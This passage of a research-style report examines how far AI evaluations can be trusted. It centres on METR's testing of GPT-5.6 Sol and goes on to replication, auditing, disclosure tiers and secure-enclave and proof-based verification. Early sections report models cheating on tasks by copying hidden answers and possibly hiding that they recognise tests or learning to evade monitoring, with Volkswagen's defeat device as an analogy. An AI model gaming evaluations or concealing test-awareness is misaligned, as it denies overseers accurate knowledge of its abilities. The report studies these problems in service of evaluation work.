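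METR had faced a milder version of the problem with GPT-5.4, which it added to its chart in April 2026. OpenAI cites this case, in which human review for cheating cut the model's horizon from about 13 hours to 6. The correction was about as large as METR's usual margin of error, which is about a factor of two in each direction. It was still worth making because counting cheats as successes usually inflates an estimate, whereas random error can push it up or down.

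For GPT-5.4, a reader can take 6 hours as the estimate and treat the 13-hour figure as a warning about the model's tendency to cheat. The rule for counting cheats matters much more for Sol because it changes how the model ranks. If cheats count as failures, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If they count as successes, Sol is far ahead of both.

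### What readers could check

Readers would probably have concluded that Sol was slightly weaker than its best rival if METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, and some would have announced an enormous leap if it had published only the 270-hour estimate. With all three estimates, readers could see that neither conclusion was safe and could choose the rule that suited their question. A company that wants working software should prefer the standard rule, because it has little use for code that passes by copying a hidden answer.

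Readers could not check whether METR had identified the right attempts as cheating. The post gave two examples, but not the number of flagged attempts, how they were spread across the tasks or how often the reviewers disagreed. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success and would probably have raised even the lowest estimate. The toy example suggests that a few misses would have little effect. If reviewers caught only 20 of the 35 cheating attempts in every 100, the horizon would rise from 11 hours to 14. It becomes extremely large only when the curve is nearly flat. Whether missed cheating would have had a similarly small effect on Sol's real estimate depends on which tasks it cheated on.

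Outsiders could not re-run most of the test either. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, and Sol was not yet on general release.

Outside researchers can do more with the models on METR's public chart, because METR releases its analysis code and data. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models to compare METR's usual method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version that gives all models the same slope. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared slope was better at predicting results that had been left out of the fit. METR had already found the same advantage in its own check in March.

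This matters for Sol because a shared slope can't flatten for one model alone. If the slope in the toy example is fixed at 1.29 and both task lengths get equal weight, counting the cheats as successes gives a horizon of about 21 hours instead of 125. The fit is poor, since it predicts success rates of 78% and 37% where the toy model has 60% and 55%, but it shows that most of the jump to 125 hours comes from letting the slope change. An outsider with Sol's results for each task could have checked how much of the 270 hours had the same cause, but the June post contained only summary figures, and METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May.

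In another outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, and asked METR for the data needed to do so. Public data therefore support METR's claims about the pace of progress better than they support any single model's horizon, and Sol's horizon was the least certain of all.

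### Whether the conclusion about risk followed

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the three estimates. This evidence led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The conclusions also assume that those models could not automate AI research either.

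OpenAI's scores are relevant evidence, but they came from the company whose model METR was judging. METR didn't list the scores in its post or say that it had reproduced them, so readers had to trust OpenAI's testing and its choice of what to share. Readers also knew that OpenAI had the right to review the post.

The trend is independent of OpenAI's scores, and it makes a horizon of 270 hours look unlikely. Going from 16 hours to 270 requires about four doublings, which would take 12 to 18 months at the rates METR had measured for models released since 2023 and since 2024. However, a trend only shows what to expect from a typical new model, and one purpose of testing a model before release is to find out whether it is an exception.

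In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, found that it was in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. For Sol, METR had no usable measurement and had to rely on the trend instead.

The conclusion was still reasonable, partly because it was so limited. Even a genuine horizon of 270 hours would not prove that a model could automate AI research. In a METR note (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that a model with a given horizon can't necessarily take over all shorter tasks. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's tasks are tidier and more self-contained than most real jobs.

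Later figures also suggest that real research is harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of its own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's tasks should complete more than half of tasks that long. These are again OpenAI's own figures, though they do show rapid improvement. METR's conclusion in June is best read as the judgement of well-informed experts rather than as a test result.

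METR's view that Sol's cheating was partly reassuring is more debatable. METR reasoned that because OpenAI had noticed Sol's open misbehaviour and told METR about incidents inside the company, it would probably notice more serious problems too. But detecting open misbehaviour is weak evidence that a company would detect concealed misbehaviour. Transformer reports that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that it recognised tests less often or that it hid this recognition more. METR acknowledged much of this. It wrote that better-behaved future models might simply have learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release can't rule this out.

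### What METR has changed since

METR had already reported that version 1.1 was running out of hard tasks in its February progress report (METR, 2026), four months before the Sol evaluation. On 20 November it released a new version of its time-horizon chart, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

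Longer tasks address one of the causes of Sol's three estimates. If the evaluator in the toy example added 128-hour tasks and the model passed only 10% of them, even with cheats counted as passes, the curve could no longer stay flat up to 125 hours. But evaluators would still have to decide which passes were honest, and reviewers would have longer transcripts to read.

Some of the new tasks also test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. A model can't pass this kind of task by finding a hidden answer file, though it might still learn what impresses the scorers.

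METR has also begun to study automation more directly than by measuring a time horizon on practice tasks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

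## The argument that an independent result must also be checkable

Readers of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had to trust METR to have identified the cheating correctly and OpenAI to have shared the right benchmark scores. Some will accept that because METR is competent and takes no money from AI companies. A stricter view is that other scientists must be able to check an outside result before anyone relies on it, however independent the evaluator. The argument for this view has four steps:

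1. Readers did not watch the test, so they have to rely either on the evaluator's word or on evidence they can examine.
2. Independence reduces the bias that comes from having a stake in the result. It does not prevent honest mistakes, weak elicitation or a badly chosen test.
3. Those errors come to light mainly when other qualified people can examine or repeat the work.
4. An outside result that nobody else can examine is therefore worth no more than the evaluator's track record.

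### Popper and Merton

McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM checklist, cite the philosopher Karl Popper and the sociologist Robert Merton in arguing that science is credible because others can scrutinise and repeat the work. They point out that AI companies say they treat safety as a science, and they publish test results in the style of scientific papers, but often leave out basic details of their methods.

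In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) proposed that only statements that different people can test may enter science. The rule covers experiments as well as theories. Popper wrote that scientists should reject a theory only when they have found an effect that others can reproduce, because "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He also saw how easily people can dismiss an awkward experiment by doubting the skill or honesty of whoever ran it. Under his rules, anyone who rejects a testable experiment needs a counter-experiment. If an evaluator publishes only a score, nobody can run a counter-experiment, so developers and sceptics can dismiss any score they dislike.

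Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* criticizes Popper using the example of Dayton Miller, who in 1925 tried to repeat Michelson and Morley's experiment on the speed of light. Miller got a different result, yet physicists did not give up Einstein's theory. This is a fair objection to the idea that scientists drop a theory as soon as a test goes against it, but a much weaker objection to the rule that results must be checkable, because other physicists could and did repeat the experiment.

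Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He suggested that they rarely cheat because their work is under "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts". One norm he described is organised scepticism, the habit of suspending judgement and examining every claim against evidence and logic. Another is that findings belong to the whole scientific community, so keeping them secret breaks the rules.

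Merton's explanation of why fraud was virtually absent from science still suggests where to expect abuse, even though the claim itself looks too optimistic today. He contrasted scientists with doctors and lawyers, whose clients mostly can't judge their work. He expected experts to abuse their authority when they answer mainly to laypeople and their peers have lost control over them. AI evaluators write largely for officials, buyers and newspaper readers, so in this respect they resemble doctors more than scientists.

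Neither writer proves that a safety test has to meet the standards of science. Popper regarded his rules as conventions, like the rules of chess, and thought people should judge them by their consequences. He also described science as a game without end, in which no result is final, whereas a company with a model to release has to decide by a certain date.

### Whose word a reader takes

Most readers rely on somebody else who has examined the evidence. The first step of the argument leaves out this option and includes only the evaluator's word and the evidence itself. Few officials would read 15,000 commands from the 50-server test even if the evaluator published them all. Most would wait to hear whether anyone competent had complained. Publication helps these readers because it lets critics the evaluator didn't choose examine the evidence.

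Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a result, though. Angermeir and colleagues could get only five of 18 apparently complete studies to run, and reviewers had evidently approved the other 13. If others could check a result but haven't, readers still have to trust the evaluator. Such a result deserves a little more trust than one whose evidence is secret, because an evaluator who reveals the evidence risks embarrassment.

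The second step is mostly right. The staff in the 50-server example were honest when they got their first score of 20%, and their independence would not have corrected it if they had stopped there. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) reasonably argues that outsiders bring different methods and notice things that insiders miss, so independence can catch some honest mistakes as well as biased ones. But those are the developer's mistakes, and outside evaluators have blind spots of their own. They also usually have less time and know less about the system.

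The third step has good examples. SecureBio's harder version of the virology test showed a gap between o1 and o3 that OpenAI's version did not show, and Nguyen and Fithian found a better way to fit METR's time-horizon curves. But METR's own reviewers caught GPT-5.4's cheating without outside help. The claim that errors come to light "mainly" through other people is hard to establish, because the public rarely hears about mistakes that evaluators correct in private, or about mistakes in work that no outsider has seen. The argument can rest on the weaker claim that outsiders are needed to question assumptions everyone on an evaluator's team shares, because the team is unlikely to question them itself.

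However, the "other qualified people" in step three could be a second evaluator or a government inspector working under a confidentiality agreement, so the step does not require public checking.

### What a track record is worth

The conclusion is too harsh in one way, because readers of a secret result have clues besides the evaluator's record. They can ask whether the evaluator had anything to gain from the result, and whether anyone who has seen the evidence would speak up if the report misrepresented it. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions is one such clue.

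In another way the conclusion is too generous. A track record is a history of being right, which people can establish only for results that someone could check. An evaluator that has written ten secret reports has experience but no record that readers can judge. METR's reputation rests partly on the analysis code and data it publishes, which outsiders have reanalysed several times. That work lends some credibility to METR's reports on models that outsiders can't test.

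Relying on reputation also conflicts with Merton's view that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. If readers believe secret results only from evaluators they already trust, a capable new organisation can earn that trust only by publishing work that others can check.

### Why investors trust audits they can't repeat

Investors rely on audits of company accounts that they can't repeat, and bank customers rely on examinations whose files they never see. If confidential checks are good enough for people's savings, it is not obvious why AI evaluations should have to meet a higher standard.

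Investors rely on more than the auditor's name. Auditors of public companies in the United States need a licence and follow common standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects their work and can punish them, and they can also be liable for false assurance. Inspectors can check an audit even though investors can't, much as technicians in Gujarat measured the same chimneys again. AI evaluation has few of these safeguards.

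| What stands behind the result | Audits of US public companies | Outside evaluation of leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required | Proposed |
| Common standards | Mandatory | Voluntary, such as AEF-1 |
| Inspection of the auditors | By the PCAOB | Proposed |
| Liability for false assurance | Established | No settled rules |

Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that outside assessment of AI lacked universally recognised standards, and suggested that national authorities accredit evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want accreditation, and a body like the PCAOB to "audit the auditors".

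Finance is an imperfect model. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had the sort of reputation that readers are meant to rely on in step four. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators would face that problem immediately, because there are only a few leading developers. The United States created the PCAOB to inspect auditors only after the Enron scandal, when trust in them had already failed. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public still tends to think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

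Copying the rules on liability wouldn't be simple either. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, cites a suggestion that if AI auditors can be liable, they should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would protect the auditors but give readers less information. Brundage and colleagues worry that small audit firms would refuse to examine the riskiest systems, since the possible damages would far exceed their fees. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone is still liable for any harm.

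Financial auditors also have the advantage that they can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, whereas nobody holds a record of how good a model is at hacking. Two competent evaluators may choose different tasks and harnesses without either being wrong. NTIA concluded that where agreed standards are missing, disclosure of an audit's scope and methods is critical to "comprehension, comparison, and credibility". On that reasoning, AI evaluators need to be more open than financial auditors, at least until AI has some of the institutions that support financial auditing.

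### Four levels of confidential audit

Brundage and colleagues don't want companies to judge their own safety and security, but they doubt that public transparency alone can replace self-assessment. Many details of a company's safety and security are legitimately confidential, and only an expert could make much sense of some of the details it could publish.

They also make a point that the four-step argument misses. Published evidence helps readers judge whether an evaluator tested a model correctly, but not whether that was the right model to test. A company's main product may be well protected while its own staff use a more dangerous version with fewer safeguards. Or the company may loosen a filter a week after the test. Other scientists could repeat the published test perfectly and miss both problems.

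Brundage and colleagues therefore propose audits of whole companies, in which auditors would get deep, secure access to confidential material. Each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how thorough the audit was. These levels are separate from the AL1 to AL3 access levels described earlier.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
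|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
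| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible, but thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which includes access to internal tools and staff, already has several features of AAL-2. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the plan. Not all the authors endorse every claim in the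 paper.

The plan conflicts with the four-step argument less than it seems to. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's tests. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should then be able to repeat most of the key steps and reach similar conclusions. The oversight body might have a second firm redo an audit, and watchdogs could measure how often different auditors agree when given the same evidence. Qualified people would check one another's work, as step three requires, although they would do so in private.

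A few checkers with good access can be as useful as many without it. Suppose each reader of a published report has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If 20 people read it independently, the chance that they all miss the mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Two auditors with full access, each with a two-in-three chance of noticing it, would both miss it about 11% of the time (⅓ × ⅓). Both figures are optimistic because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which is probably a bigger problem for two auditors from the same small profession than for 20 strangers.

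The plan's main weakness is that the second auditor and the inspectors mostly don't exist yet. Until they do, someone who reads the public summary of a confidential audit has to trust one well-informed organisation. Deeper access can make the public report harder to check, because more of the evidence is confidential. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, it was in a much better position to reach the right answer than an evaluator with ordinary access. But because of the redactions, its readers could not examine most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

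### Volkswagen's diesels

McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, the tobacco industry and Merck's painkiller Vioxx as warnings about companies that present flawed or selective evidence of safety. The Volkswagen case is also a good test of the four-step argument, because outsiders exposed the problem using a published method.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car for nearly 4,000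 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars also went through a laboratory test on rollers at the California regulator's facility.

*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much as the standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The team published its full report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues), in May 2014. California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then investigated, and their tests found emissions up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *Volkswagen Software Cheated Emissions Test* (SEJ, 2015).

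In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. This software recognised an official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back afterwards. About 482,000 cars in the United States had it. The regulators later reported evidence of defeat devices in larger engines too, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*.

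The case supports step two of the argument. The EPA had no stake in Volkswagen's success, yet its routine laboratory checks had missed the problem. If the EPA had repeated the laboratory test, the software would have recognised it and produced the same low reading. Only a different test of the same question revealed the discrepancy. AI evaluators similarly worry about models that recognise a test, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to in Apollo Research's experiments.

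The case also shows why a published method is useful to an outsider with no power over the company. Regulators could measure the cars themselves instead of taking the university team's word for its findings, and Volkswagen could have run its own road tests if it thought the figures were wrong. Without a published method, the claim that two cars polluted too much would have been far easier to dismiss.

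But open road tests showed the engineers only that emissions were too high, not that software was responsible. The company explained the cause under pressure from regulators who decide which cars it may sell. This supports Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine the inside of a company as well as its products.

The same success is harder to achieve with AI for two reasons. Anyone can buy or rent a Jetta, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. AI models can also be replaced before a slow investigation ends. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) dates the project's first contact to November 2012, and Volkswagen's admission came 16 months after the report, when the cars were still on the road. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about five months after METR's report on Sol, so a 16-month check might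 cover a model that few people still used.

### Credible and true

A result is credible if readers have good reason to believe it, which is different from being true. Volkswagen's diesels passed the official emissions test for years. Any laboratory with the right equipment could have reproduced that result, but it was badly misleading about emissions on the road. People inside Volkswagen knew the true emissions and kept them secret.

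An AI evaluator could likewise publish every transcript from the 50 servers and still be wrong about what the model could do to a real company's network. A government institute that relies on secret intelligence could be right about a danger that it can't document in public. The missing evidence gives readers less to go on, but it isn't a sign that the warning is false. How much evidence they need depends on the decision. A secret warning from a competent evaluator might justify another week of tests before a release, because an unnecessary week does relatively little harm. A secret assurance that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon needs much stronger support, because if it is wrong, the company may release the model without the protections it needs.

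## What evaluators withhold and what can stand in for open replication

A claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon needs strong evidence, but much of that evidence comes from test questions about how to build one. To repeat the test, other scientists would need the questions, the correct answers and the methods that got the best performance from the model. Someone planning an attack would want the same things. Publication can't be undone, and it can also ruin the test for later models, because developers may train them on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

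This objection to openness is decisive for some tests. But evaluators and developers often leave out more than it justifies, and several substitutes can partly replace open replication.

### Harm, contamination and company secrets

Some evaluation material could help someone do harm, such as detailed answers about weapons or the exact wording of a jailbreak. In its guidance for ISED, Canada's AI Safety Institute warns that a full account of a jailbreak test would show the public, step by step, how to attack the model. Even a result published without such details can be hazardous. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises against drawing attention to a model that is especially good at producing dangerous information and has weak safeguards. The risk of harm is a reason to keep material from the public, but not from a government institute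 whose job is to guard against the danger. The Forum also suggests that evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The risk of contamination is a reason to withhold test questions and answers, even harmless ones such as school mathematics problems. The aim is to keep them from anyone who trains models, including the developer of the model under test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. But contamination is no reason to withhold the harness, the grading method or the scores, and it stops mattering once the evaluator retires the test.

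Company confidentiality mainly protects the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), the training data and techniques that rivals could copy. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), so their owners have a strong commercial reason to guard the weights. They also have a security reason, because attackers could misuse stolen weights. Protecting trade secrets can justify removing a technique from a public report, but not removing an unflattering score.

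Reed and colleagues point out that a developer may withhold its elicitation methods because it is worried about attackers or about rivals. The developer should say which, because the reason affects who can safely check the methods. Another AI company could check a method that is secret only because attackers might use it, but not one that is secret because it is commercially valuable. A government institute could check both. Neither reason justifies leaving out the number of questions, their writers' qualifications, the margin of error or the number of refusals.

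### Caution or openness as the default

The Frontier Model Forum drew up its tiers in March 2025 for tests of biological abilities.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, an example question, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, an outline of elicitation methods |
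| 3 | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers are deliberately cautious. Information should reach a wider audience only if there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm, and some items can move to a more restricted tier if a result is alarming.

Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum found too little consensus to put them in tier 1. It suggests publishing less specific information, such as the hours spent on elicitation or whether the model had tools. In the example of the 50 servers, a report on the first run could have followed that advice without mentioning the 100-command limit, which cut off many promising attacks.

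Some experts also argued for more openness in every category when an evaluator claims that a model lacks an ability. If the model can't do something, details of the test are less dangerous, and outsiders need them to judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough. This is slightly circular, because the details are safest to publish if the claim is true, and readers want them to find out whether it is. A method that fails on one model may also work on the next. But the proposal calls for the most openness where an undetected mistake would do the most damage. By contrast, the Forum accepts that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A sudden loss of detail may therefore be a warning.

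The Canadian institute, by contrast, makes openness the default and expects evaluators to think through each omission. Its list of exceptions includes dangerous datasets, test items that could leak into training data, and insights from adversarial testing, but not company confidentiality. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, does give proprietary concerns as a reason to withhold training data and custom tests.

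Both approaches would keep the same weapons questions secret. They differ most over borderline material, such as an ordinary prompt or a token limit. The Canadian default is to publish such material unless evaluators can explain how it would help an attacker, while the Forum's is to restrict it unless they are confident that it wouldn't. The Canadian default seems better for readers because evaluators can usually name the harm they fear, but hardly anyone can be highly confident that a technical detail is harmless.

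### Sample questions, holdout sets and marker strings

Evaluators can show what kind of knowledge a test requires by publishing one question with the dangerous details redacted. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that calls for a laboratory protocol. They remove the name of the pathogen and the trait to be changed, but readers can still see that an answer needs four parts, that the missing steps run to about 600 words, and that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist could tell that the test requires planning as well as recall, but not whether the answer key is correct. Because the evaluator chooses the question, readers also depend on an honest account of how typical it is. If a dataset is too dangerous to share, ISED recommends explaining how it was created and validated, perhaps with made-up examples.

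A holdout set, a group of test items that the evaluator keeps private, can reveal contamination. SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on its holdout tasks with their scores on its other tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 shared tasks but only 60% of 50 private ones. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the private tasks might be harder. To find out, the evaluator could test an older model whose training ended before the shared tasks came out. If that model does equally well on both sets, contamination becomes the likelier cause. To check this, readers need only the four scores and the sizes of the two sets, which don't reveal any questions.

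But with only 50 private tasks, the evaluator would usually miss contamination that added 10 points, which is one argument for a large holdout set. Another, according to the Canadian institute, is that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. The institute thinks evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of a test, though it says the right amount is still under debate.

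Marker strings, also called canary strings, are long random sequences of characters that evaluators put in their test files. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on material from the file. A model that can't complete it may still have seen the questions, because someone may have copied them without the string. SecureBio adds these strings and checks whether its tasks have leaked onto public sites.

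SecureBio reports only summary scores so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for. But outsiders need question-by-question results to compare two models precisely. Evaluators could solve most of this problem, without identifying any questions, by publishing two more totals: how many questions only the first model got right, and how many only the second did. In the earlier example of two models that disagreed on 80 of 1,000 questions, the totals 20 and 60 are enough to calculate the 1.7-point margin of error.

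### Attestations, redaction statements and second evaluators

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) allows a trusted outsider, such as a government institute, to vouch for withheld details in a signed statement called an attestation. The system card must include this statement. If only secret details could show that the elicitation was thorough, STREAM asks the outsider to vouch for its thoroughness.

The value of an attestation depends on its wording. "We received the prompts" establishes only that the developer sent them. "Two of our engineers read the prompts and 40 transcripts, and found no failures caused by the setup" could embarrass the institute if it were wrong. A good attestation would list what the institute saw, checked and did not check. The institute also needs access, which UK AISI reportedly lacked for several important models in September 2026.

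A statement on whether redactions affect the conclusions, like the one in METR's four-company study, takes much less work to produce. It is most useful when someone other than the evaluator made the redactions, because if an evaluator removes hazardous details from its own report, the statement is only its opinion of its own work. SecureBio reduces this problem by using outside judgement on what counts as hazardous, either from an existing list, the BioTIER refusal set, or from people in universities, civil society and governments.

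Having a second trusted evaluator re-run an evaluation is the closest substitute for open replication, because it can catch problems that someone who only reads the paperwork would probably miss. But every extra copy of a private test can leak. The Forum puts private test sets in tier 3, for material that evaluators should generally not share even within trusted networks, though it adds in a footnote that sharing them with other evaluators may sometimes be worthwhile. The second team could also run the test on the first team's computers without taking a copy. The Canadian institute thinks the members of the international network of government institutes are well suited to keep and run private test sets.

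### Secure hardware

All of these substitutes require trusting someone, and private questions are hard to keep private. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer's computers receive every question as plain text. Evaluators usually rely on contracts and promises not to keep logs. Secure hardware could replace some of that trust.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software inside, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hash with a key that only a genuine chip can have. Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect. The developer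 then uploads its encrypted model, and the evaluator its encrypted questions. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that also signs a statement linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone could later confirm that a score belonged to a particular model and test without seeing either. But the prototype had no GPU, the chip that normally runs language models, and could handle only a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

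OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial on GPUs with Anthropic and staff of the UK institute. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that did involve real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

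The computing overhead was under 5%, and Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the bigger obstacle. But AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. The full design lets each side hide parts of its code only if those parts use approved functions that can't send data out. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much work to remove, so AVERI went ahead without being able to check all of it. Outsiders also can't reproduce the fingerprint by rebuilding the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint report.

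An enclave's guarantees are supposed to hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot the cloud provider was also the company under test, so the arrangement was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. A neutral cloud provider would help. The pilot also used only one GPU, whereas the largest models need many linked together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. The US government institute is also interested in the approach, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research agreement.

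### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that an outside evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. It could if the replies in the test and the replies to customers came with proofs for the same fingerprint.

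Anthropic released this prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. On one GPU, it handles about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. It is also limited to 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't cover replies that involve random sampling. It proves the behaviour of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and can reply differently from the original.

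*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system from the same month, deals with some of these limits. Its proofs cover replies in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, including random sampling, for open models with about 32 billion parameters. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so *Sable* suits only models whose weights are already public. Its whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and the mismatches add up over a long reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) needs no whole-number version and produces proofs for models as companies serve them.

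FlashProve is still impractical for long agent tests. UK AISI's simpler hacking tests allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Fifty attempts of that length would take FlashProve about 13 days on one GPU, even if it could handle such long contexts.

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can establish which model answered which questions, but not that the questions were good or the harness strong. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so proof that regulators had tested the right car would not have exposed the cheating. Without a public log of every run, an evaluator could also repeat a test ten times and publish only the score it liked.

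### Thirty-three questions about biological weapons

The private set of 33 questions in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 was titled "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and Reed and colleagues attribute it to the consulting firm Deloitte. Suppose a reader knows only this title and that a model answered 20 of the questions correctly (an invented score). The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 75%, and the reader still can't tell whether the model was reciting facts or showing expertise.

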